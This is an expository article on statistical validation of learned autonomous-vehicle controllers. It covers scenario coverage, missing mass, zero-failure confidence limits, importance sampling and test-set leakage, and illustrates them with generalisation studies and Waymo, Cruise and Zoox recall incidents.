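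SCOUT takes about seven seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average recall was 79% and its precision 82%, but both were measured against the automatic tool's labels, so these scores partly reflect how closely SCOUT matches that tool. The averages also understate how much false alarms matter for coverage. If a conflict never occurs in 10,000 scenes but SCOUT reports it in 0.1% of them, the database appears to contain ten examples, enough for full coverage at n = 10. SCOUT is therefore better suited to finding candidates for a person to check than to certifying that a category is present.

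### Whether the set resembles real traffic

A set can contain every category and still have the wrong proportions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this with the total variation distance:

```
distance = ½ × Σ |share in the test set – share on the road|
```

If half the tests but only 20% of real driving take place in rain, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A distance of 0 means identical proportions, and 1 means no overlap. A low distance is not always desirable, because testers add difficult scenarios on purpose. A low distance matters most when they want to use test results to estimate the failure rate on the road.

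The shares on the road are uncertain, especially for rare combinations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore combine the observed counts with a prior estimate, for instance from weather records, and vary the prior's weight. Suppose the prior estimate for rain at night on a country road is 2%, and none of 50 observed scenarios falls into that category. If the prior counts as much as 5 observations, the new estimate is 0.18%. If it counts as much as 20, the estimate is 0.57%. After 5,000 observations without a single case, both estimates are below 0.01%. Varying the weight gives an interval for each share and therefore for the distance. A wide interval suggests that the analyst needs more data from the road.

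In the worked example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,600 artificial scenarios deliberately overrepresent bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. The set's distance from the road statistics is still only 0.001 to 0.005, and they call the set highly representative. But the distance shrinks almost to zero as the prior loses weight, as it would if the road counts were taken from the test set itself. So although the example shows how to do the calculation, it appears to compare the set largely with itself. The researchers acknowledge that this is a general danger, since test scenarios and road statistics often come from the same limited recordings.

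### A trailer without a label

If the car in the Dutch cut-in had been towing a low, empty trailer four metres long, and the recording car's software had detected only the car, the database would store a gap of 22 metres, although the gap to the trailer was about 18. Every label would be present, and the values would fall into an ordinary cell of the grid. In the Good–Turing estimate, the event would count as one more example of a common category. None of these measures could reveal the trailer, because no one chose a label for it.

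Clustering does not help here either. The network of Roßberg and colleagues receives only positions and speeds, and the graph of Mühlenstädt and Bause contains only a vehicle. SCOUT uses richer sensor data, which may show the trailer, but it can only assign one of its 68 labels. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp regard such gaps as a lack of completeness, which they distinguish from coverage, and leave measuring it to future research.

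Clustering can still find some factors that nobody thought to name. If drivers with trailers change lanes more slowly, a network might put many of their cut-ins into a separate group, and a technician who watched the videos could discover why. This works only if the unnamed factor affects something that the sensors recorded and the network receives. For example, a patch of ice that has not yet made anyone slide would not show up in the positions and speeds.

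When someone does notice the trailer and adds it as an eleventh attribute, with the values "yes" and "no", the number of pairs rises from 720 to 800. The thirty earlier tests, all without a trailer, contain 760 of these pairs, so their coverage drops from 100% to 95% even though the tests have not changed.

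## What a clean test record proves

A learned controller that passes 10,000 held-out cut-ins without a failure may still fail occasionally on the road, because a controller with a low failure rate can pass that many tests by luck. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of tests passed without a failure grows, and a tester can use that number to calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

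### From zero failures to an upper limit

The calculation is the same as for a rare category that n draws all miss. If the controller fails in a share p of all cut-ins, it passes n independent ones with probability (1 – p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row is about 1 in 22,000. At 1 in 10,000, it is 37%. By convention, testers rule out every rate at which a clean record would have a probability below 5%, which leaves an upper limit of

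```
p = 1 – 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n
```

If a controller passes all 10,000 tests, its failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If a cut-in happens every 17 km, the controller could still fail once every 57,000 km. The limit rises to 4.7 in 10,000 if the controller fails one of the 10,000 tests, and to 6.3 in 10,000 if it fails two.

95% confidence means that a controller worse than the limit has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean that a controller with a clean record has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. That chance also depends on which controllers are submitted, and if a company submits only controllers worse than the limit, it is zero.

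The limit also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for dangers that arise without a technical fault, uses the same formula to set a test distance but prescribes no confidence level. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard's example uses 67%. At that level, the same 10,000 passes would support a limit of 1.1 in 10,000.

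The formula assumes that the tester draws the cut-ins at random from the traffic the controller will drive in, that the results are independent and that the software stays the same. It also assumes that every recorded pass is correct, so an error in the simulator carries over into the limit.

### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of this formula counts miles instead of scenarios. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer is

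```
3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death
```

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles would be enough for them, and the same fleet could drive that distance in two months.

Kalra and Paddock call the 275 million miles a theoretical lower bound because it assumes a perfect record. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need to drive it more than 11 billion miles, or about five centuries with the same hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

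The argument assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk and that the human death rate is fixed. But Kalra and Paddock point out that the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND later gave 1.12 for 2015. The benchmark covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads, so a system that drives only on motorways would need a different one.

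A larger fleet could finish sooner, in 15 months with a thousand cars, but developers usually update their vehicles during road testing, and the count may start over with each retrained version.

### Tests chosen for their difficulty

Scenario testing gets more out of each run by concentrating on hard cases, but the tests then no longer resemble ordinary traffic. To estimate the failure rate on the road, the tester weights each result by the scenario's share on the road divided by its share in the test set, the same kind of ratio as in the weighted training described earlier. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Suppose 1% of real cut-ins are severe, with a very short gap and a large speed difference, and the tester makes them half of the 10,000 tests:

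| | Ordinary cut-ins | Severe cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road | 99% | 1% |
| Tests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 0 | 40 |
| Weight of each result | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The controller failed 40 of the 10,000 tests, or 0.4%. Each failure has a weight of 0.02, so the weighted estimate is 40 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.8 failures per 10,000 real cut-ins. Without the weights, the tester would have overestimated the failure rate by a factor of 50. A random draw of 10,000 real cut-ins would have contained only about 100 severe ones, and there is a 45% chance that the controller would have passed them all.

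The estimate depends directly on the 1%. If severe cut-ins make up 3% of the total, the rate is 2.4 in 10,000, and running more simulations won't expose the mistake. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) obtains such frequencies by counting scenarios in recordings, and assumes that the recording conditions match the operating domain. Even when they do, estimates from small counts are unreliable. A tester who found two severe cases among the 161 German cut-ins would estimate 1.2%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 4%.

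The ordinary cut-ins also leave some doubt, despite their clean result. With only 5,000 passes, their failure rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, much more than the 0.8 in 10,000 from the severe ones. Testing hard cases saves effort only if failures are concentrated there, which is uncertain because the hard cases differ from one system to the next.

Results from a search program are even harder to use, because the tester may not know how likely the program was to choose each scenario and so cannot calculate the weights.

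Finding more failures does not always make the car safer. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. A team could fix hundreds of such faults with little effect on safety.

Neither targeted nor random testing is always better at exposing faults. Suppose all failures lie in one of 100 logical scenarios, and the tester can run 10,000 tests. Targeted testing that divides the tests equally gives the faulty scenario 100. Random testing samples scenarios in proportion to their share of traffic, so the faulty scenario would get only about 10 tests if it made up 0.1% of traffic, but about 1,000 if it made up 10%. Targeted testing is therefore more likely to expose the fault in the first case,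 and random testing in the second.

### What the database leaves out

All these calculations concern situations that the tester can draw. A tester who generates scenarios from a database draws only from the categories in it, so the overall failure rate has two parts:

```
overall rate = (1 – m) × rate in represented categories
                   + m × rate in absent categories
```

Here m is the missing mass, which was 0.0023 in the earlier example. If the scenarios in that example are cut-ins, a car would meet a type of cut-in that is not in the database about every 7,400 km.

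Tests from the database provide an upper limit only for the first rate. Without any knowledge of the second, the tester has to allow for the possibility that the controller fails in every absent category. The table gives the limits per 10,000 scenarios:

| Clean passes from the database | Limit in represented categories | Limit overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 23.3 |
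| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 23.0 |

The overall limit never falls below m, which is 23 in 10,000. After 10,000 passed tests, another 990,000 lower the limit by only about a tenth. The controller may handle most absent categories well, but these tests do not show that it does.

How well the controller has to handle situations absent from the database depends on the target failure rate. If it never failed in the represented situations, it could fail in 13% of the absent ones and still meet an overall target of 3 failures in 10,000. For a target of 1 in 10 million, it could fail in only about 1 in 23,000 of them, so it would have to be very reliable in situations that nobody has described.

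ISO 21448 requires the evaluation to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

One option is to collect fresh scenarios for the test. If the 10,000 cut-ins are new random recordings from the road, about 23 of them should belong to categories absent from the old database. The limit of 3 in 10,000 then applies to all cut-ins in that traffic, whether or not the database has a category for them. But the recording cars have to drive about 170,000 km, and the developers must not have trained the controller on any of the new recordings.

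The developers could also withhold categories from training. They would remove the 23 scenarios that are the only examples of their category, train the controller on the rest and then test it on those 23. Each represents a category that the controller was not trained on, by the same reasoning used to estimate m. If the controller passes all 23, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 12% for the second rate, and the absent categories contribute at most 2.8 failures per 10,000 scenarios instead of 23. The result depends on the same assumptions about sampling and labels as m itself.

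A safety case can also use crash records to set a limit on what its analysis has missed. *The missing link* (2021) considers a list of typical pre-crash situations from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. The list accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% could serve as the basis for the limit. The weakness of this limit, as with all accident records, is that nearly all the drivers were human.

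Categories with very few examples are also a problem, because even a thousand generated variants of a single recording may all share a feature that other events of that kind lack. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends missing mass to categories with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. Suppose the minimum is two examples, and 15 categories in the database occur exactly twice. The categories with a single example then make up about 2 × 15 / 10,000 = 0.3% of traffic by Good's method, in addition to the 0.23% from categories with none.

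### Leaks and repeated use of the test set

A clean record means less if the controller has already trained on the test scenarios. This can happen without anyone copying a file. Two cars may have recorded the same cut-in, or a technician may have split one drive into overlapping segments and put them in different sets. A tester may also generate "new" cut-ins by slightly changing the values of one from the training set.

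If a controller passes all 10,000 tests but 9,000 of them are near copies of training scenarios, only the other 1,000 provide independent evidence, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate rises from 3 to 30 in 10,000. Developers can keep many such copies out of the test set by dividing the recordings between training and testing by day and place before cutting them up or generating variants.

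Even without a leak, similar tests, such as cut-ins from the same traffic jam, provide weaker evidence because their results are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this dependence. In its calculations, several failures in a row require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread over the record.

Reusing one test set causes a different error. A controller with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 cut-ins has a 5% chance of a clean record. If a team trains 20 such controllers and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The team may then release a controller that passed, although it is no better than the others.

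If the team fixes the number of versions in advance, it can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% by 20. The formula then gives about 6/n, so 10,000 passes support only a failure rate below about 6 in 10,000. The correction does not help if the developers look at the failed scenarios and adjust the training until each one passes. The test set has then become part of the training data, and they need a new test set.

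Testers can also mislead themselves by extending a test after a failure. Suppose they plan 10,000 runs, see one failure and continue to about 15,800, the number at which one failure would be acceptable if they had planned it from the start. A controller whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore rules out such extensions under the ordinary test. Sequential tests let testers check results as they arrive, but shortening the minimum distance at 99% confidence would mean accepting a risk of more than 92% of rejecting a system that is good enough.

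### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure formula doesn't use anything the developers knew before testing. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

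Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then

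```
θ(1 – ε)^n / [θ(1 – ε)^n + (1 – θ)(1 – p)^n]
```

In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 – θ, is all on failure rates just above p. Such rates are too high to accept but low enough to produce a long clean record.

Zhao, Salako and their co-authors apply this to Kalra and Paddock's example, with an engineering goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million.

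The same calculation works for scenarios. Suppose a controller passes 10,000 scenarios without a failure. With 90% prior confidence that its failure rate is at most one in a million, those passes support an upper limit on the rate of about 80 in a million. With 10% prior confidence, the limit is about 500 in a million. The prior can therefore matter more than several thousand extra tests.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple safety system that monitors the learned controller and can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods if it contains no learned parts. The record of similar systems can also support this confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method among its templates and concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the test distance to a feasible level.

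A new software version brings back some of the doubt. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death, the new one needs no further miles if the assessor is certain it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80% confidence. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor now has only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, rather than direct confidence that it meets the engineering goal.

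*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds no accepted way to turn expert knowledge or experience with earlier systems into an informative prior, and notes that even small software changes can alter behaviour considerably. Until such a method exists, it recommends a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, which does not reduce the required test distance. It also compares ten ways to reduce test driving, including scenario testing, and concludes that none can fully replace test driving.

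The test records can also lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In a made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A coarser log would record only "four failures". The paper shows that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It also describes an earlier proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release vehicles in stages. Each stage limits the risk while the evidence is weak, and safe driving in one stage supports a prediction for the next.

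Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the problem of absent categories only if the prior evidence applies to them. Confidence gained from simulations on the same database does not apply to those categories. A backup system that brakes for any obstacle, even one it does not recognise, might provide such evidence. If it prevented 19 of every 20 failures in absent categories, those categories would contribute at most 1.15 failures per 10,000 scenarios, even if the learned controller failed in every scenario from them. The developers would still have to show that the backup works that often, which they cannot do with scenarios drawn from the database.

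## How controllers behave in situations the scenario set lacks

The overall limit in the last section is pessimistic, because it allows for a controller that fails in every category the database lacks. ITU's *Certification of AVs* (2020), a presentation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is far more optimistic. It outlines an approval scheme in which manufacturers simulate every relevant scenario in a database and repeat a small fraction of them on a test track. According to the presentation, with enough coverage one can expect that a system "would react effectively in those remaining and unknown scenarios".

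The presentation cites no experiment for this claim and does not define how much coverage is enough. The scheme also assesses whether a system recognises its operating domain and how it responds when something goes wrong, so it does not rely on the database alone. But if the claim is true, a good result on a database supports confidence in the system well beyond the scenarios tested.

Controllers may be able to handle situations the scenario set lacks because those situations share features with ones it includes. A controller that has learned to brake for cars, lorries and motorcycles may well brake for a horse-drawn cart, because the gap shrinks in each case. If its response depends on the gap, the set doesn't have to include a cart. People also learn to drive without meeting every kind of obstacle in their lessons.

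A controller can earn the same training score whether or not it learns the general skill. Suppose every training scenario with roadworks contains cones, and the correct response is always to change lane. "Change lane if there are cones" and "change lane if something blocks the road" then produce identical actions and earn the same score. Telling the rules apart requires a scenario in which they produce different actions, such as cones beside the road or a fallen tree without cones, rather than more roadworks with cones.

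### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. The examples here are made up:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The controller passes a tested cut-in | It crashes in a tested cut-in with a very short headway |
| Unknown | It would brake for a horse-drawn cart, which nobody has tested | It would ignore a low trailer, which nobody has tested |

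Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or narrowing its operating domain. To reduce the number of unknown ones, they first have to find them. In these terms, the ITU presentation predicts that few unknown hazardous scenarios will remain once a system handles a broad set of known ones.

DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry, treats scenario generation mainly as a way to reduce the number of unknown scenarios, and leaves assessing their danger to a later risk analysis. Analysts list driving environments, manoeuvres and events that typically precede a collision, then combine them. They include every combination in the risk analysis, even if they only mark it as implausible there. This makes them less likely to miss a combination of listed items, but doesn't help them find an environment, manoeuvre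 or event that nobody listed.

According to DGITM's summary, the European approval rules of 2022 require a driverless system to detect and respond to roadworks, accidents, police officers and emergency vehicles. Regulators have therefore known about these categories for years, although each contains too many variants to list.

### New examples and new kinds of situation

A held-out scenario is usually a new example of a kind the controller has trained on. For example, Cornelisse and colleagues took their training and held-out scenarios from the same Waymo recordings, so the matching scores on the two sets are little evidence of how the controller would behave in traffic that the recordings lack.

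*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of generalisation with one simulator. The simulator builds maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, and adds traffic. Controllers trained on a single map did much worse on new maps from the same simulator. As the number of training maps grew, success on new maps rose until it matched success in training.

The researchers then tested these controllers on 100 real traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. Training on more generated maps did not improve the controllers' performance on these scenes. The researchers also kept the training set at 100 scenes and replaced generated scenes with recorded ones. Controllers trained on a larger share of recorded scenes did better on the real test scenes. A developer who reports high coverage of a generator's output has therefore not shown how the controller will do on real roads.

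Simple hand-written rules sometimes generalise better than learned ones. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the path and speed, on scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving. The best of the existing learned planners scored 72 out of 100 in reactive traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model, a rule more than twenty years old, scored 77. It follows the middle of the lane and sets the acceleration with one formula:

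```
acceleration = a × [1 – (v / v0)^δ – (s* / s)²]
```

Here v is the car's speed, v0 the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the car should keep. The engineer chooses the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term reaches 1 and the car stops accelerating. The formula doesn't depend on the type of vehicle ahead, so it works for a cart as well as for a car, provided the sensors detect the cart.

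The rule also handles some situations badly, because it never changes lane. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) first searched the nuPlan test set for hard cases. The leading planner, PDM-Closed, scored below 60 in 51 scenarios. Of these, 28 had a faulty simulation or unrealistic traffic, and 13 were basic driving situations. The other ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging cars, some of which also came from weaknesses in the simulated traffic.

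The researchers therefore built their own test, interPlan, by adding roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes to nuPlan recordings. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, and none of the planners had trained on them.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
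| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |

These scores overstate the danger, because a planner that stops behind an obstacle and stays there scores zero, the same as one that causes a crash. In one accident scene, PDM-Closed stopped before the wrecked cars. Like the older rule, it cannot change lanes, so more testing on ordinary scenarios would not have prepared it for a blocked lane. Its score of 92 on the ordinary scenarios mainly reflects how rarely they required a lane change.

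These planners are from 2024 and earlier, but the test is still used. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds a new set of 80 scenarios with interPlan's tools and reports the results separately from the original scores.

### Current models in altered scenes

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured the effect of a scene change more precisely. They built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. Seven learned driving models successfully completed an average of 63% of the unchanged routes and 48% of the changed ones. The average relative drop was 22.8%.

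The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. For the four models that drove reliably on the unchanged routes, the table gives a score that combines success with driving quality.

| Task on the changed route | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Steer around something | Roadworks lack their usual warning sign | 33.6% |
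| Do something rarely shown in training | Wait because the whole road is blocked | 53.6% |

The first row supports the ITU presentation, since the models had learned a fairly general response of slowing for things ahead. They did best when they only had to ignore something irrelevant, such as a crowd on the pavement. Steering around obstacles depended much more on familiar cues. The model PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, saw its score at roadworks fall from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. Another model, TransFuser++, failed completely when they removed the sign. Both had apparently learned something close to the cone rule above.

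The four models tended to keep following the lane in strange situations when they should have stopped or waited. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed.

These results leave open whether enough coverage would work, because CARLA's standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects and layouts, which gave the models little reason to learn broader rules. Gerstenecker and colleagues also caution that the results may not transfer to real roads. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so the routes were solvable, but the researchers had extended the driver's rules to handle them.

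Controllers also have difficulty in new cities. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a model trained only on recordings from Boston planned paths for three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The average distance between its path and the human driver's rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adjusting the model during the test reduced the errors in all three districts. In one district, the collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25%, still far above the Boston rate. Since the test compares plans with recorded drives, it doesn't show whether the car would have recovered from its errors.

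In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three driving policies trained in one simulated town had average success rates of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% in four other towns. Such low rates are unsurprising after training in a single town. The policy with the lowest success rate also had the mildest collisions, at an average of 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two, so milder collisions do not necessarily mean that a controller succeeds more often.

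*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more encouraging results. With a learned correction added, existing driving models had overall scores in unseen scenes comparable to those in training scenes. However, part of the test used ordinary driving, where an unseen scene may differ from a training scene only in its details.

Together, the experiments suggest that skills transfer best when a new situation calls for a response the controller already gives to something similar. If the database lacks a type of obstacle for which braking is the right response, training on other obstacles may be enough. But if the car would have to wait at a blocked road or cross into the oncoming lane, the developer needs scenarios that require that response.

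### Failures on public roads

When a controller fails in service, either the situation was missing from the scenario set, it was there with a wrong label or description, or the controller had trained or been tested on it and failed anyway. Outsiders cannot check directly which of these happened because companies keep most of their scenario sets private. They can only infer it from the car's behaviour and from recall reports, in which American manufacturers describe safety defects to NHTSA.

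Waymo's recalls over poles and gates are early examples. In May 2024, one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo said its software had rated the potential damage from hitting such objects too low. It issued another recall in 2025 after minor collisions with gates and chains. All of these objects are ordinary, and the pole crash suggests the software misjudged a hazard, which can happen even if the database contains many poles.

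The school-bus failures are clearer. American drivers must stop for a school bus that displays flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records an investigation that the agency opened on 17 October 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo states that the defect could make cars stopped or stopping for a bus set off again too early. These cars had begun the right response, so the situation was not wholly new to the software.

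Waymo's robotaxis also continued to run school bus stop signs after a software update meant to fix the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations and, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, counted at least five after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most incidents came after the remedy date. By then Waymo had strong reason to include school-bus scenarios in its tests. If it did, either the scenarios missed the variants that mattered or good results in them did not carry over to the road. The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, has not yet determined the cause.

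In the flood cases, the cars also detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed for a possibly impassable flooded lane but did not stop. On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo car into a creek. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty car had needed rescue from high water there on 4 April.

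Cars drove at speed into motorway sections closed for roadworks because the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 events, including five in the Phoenix area on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay area on 18 May. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, so a situation that is rare for one car can cause many failures in a day.

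Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to motorways on 25 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). The return suggests that the company was satisfied with its tests of the fix. Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways throughout the United States.

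On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car crashed at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. AutoSpies adds that the car had stopped as instructed, then moved forward when the junction looked clear and collided with another vehicle. A database could easily include either an officer signalling "stop" or an apparently clear junction, but this situation required the car to retain the officer's instruction while the junction looked clear.

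Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how automated cars respond in emergencies.

Few of these events belong to a category nobody had thought of. Roadworks and police officers were already in the European rules of 2022, although those rules do not apply in the United States. More often, the cars met an unusual variant of a known category, or recognised the hazard but responded badly. A missing-mass estimate based on broad categories would not count these variants.

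The record does not show how often controllers fail in new situations, because recalls list only failures. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. Its cars must meet many unfamiliar situations on those trips, and most seem to pass without an accident. This gives some support to the ITU presentation, but calculating a failure rate would require a count of the unfamiliar situations.

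### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A controller doesn't need to handle every new situation if the car can recognise the situation in time and do something safe. One safeguard checks whether the car is still within its operating domain. It compares the location, road type, weather and speed with the developers' limits, and it may refuse a trip or end one early. NHTSA (2026) confirmed that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after the San Antonio flood, while it worked on a permanent remedy. These measures protect a car even if its controller would mishandle floodwater.

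The check works only for conditions that someone has listed and that the car can measure or look up. If a road crew closed a motorway lane ten minutes ago, the map may still show it as open. The car then has to recognise the closure itself, which some of the Waymo cars may have failed to do.

Unfamiliar input can also be detected without a predefined list. A program estimates how much the current scene differs from those in the training set, for instance by measuring how badly a network reconstructs it, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also produces more false alarms. Developers can also train several networks and treat large differences between their outputs as a warning.

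Suppose 23 of every 10,000 cut-ins belong to absent categories, as in the earlier example. A detector that catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary cut-ins would perform like this:

| | Cut-ins | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent categories | 23 | 21 | 2 |
| Represented categories | 9,977 | 100 | 9,877 |

Five of every six alarms would be false, and the car would raise an alarm about every 1,400 km. If every alarm led to a safe outcome, categories missing from the scenario set could cause at most about two failures per 10,000 cut-ins, instead of 23. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to ten but miss half of the unfamiliar cut-ins.

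The 90% is an assumption, and measured miss rates for complete cars are scarce. To measure one, testers must invent unfamiliar scenes or withhold some from training, and the result applies only to those kinds of novelty. *Fail2Drive* tests driving models without a separate detector, but it shows how often such models fail to adapt. With pedestrians walking in the lane ahead, the model SimLingo collided in 87% of runs. On routes with altered stop signs, it committed stop violations in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%, mostly because it stopped too far from the line.

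Some dangerous scenes would not trigger such a detector. Roadworks without a warning sign can look more like an ordinary road than roadworks with one. When traffic hid the police officer, the visible part of the junction may have looked normal. By contrast, a parade float on a trailer looks very strange but may only require the controller to wait.

### When stopping is dangerous

After an alarm, the usual fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops, if possible beside the road. This manoeuvre needs its own software, because the models in *Fail2Drive* often kept driving when they should have stopped. It still carries some risk, since a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle.

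A car braking gently from 120 km/h, at 4 m/s², needs about eight seconds and 140 metres to stop. A driver who then comes round a bend behind it at the same speed needs about 120 metres to stop, assuming the delays and braking force of the fixed-delay driver in Regulation No. 157. If the bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it unless they can steer around it. Alarms occur once every 1,400 km and are mostly false, so such stops could add more risk than they remove.

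A whole fleet may also stop at once. In December 2025, Waymo cars halted in traffic during power cuts in San Francisco and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK. A single car waiting at a dark traffic light causes little trouble, so a test with one automated car would not reveal this problem.

Pulling over after a crash can be worse than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about six metres. That response was reasonable for a side impact, and collisions were a known category, but the tests of the pull-over manoeuvre may not have included a person trapped under the car.

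## Aircraft collision avoidance, trained and approved on simulated encounters

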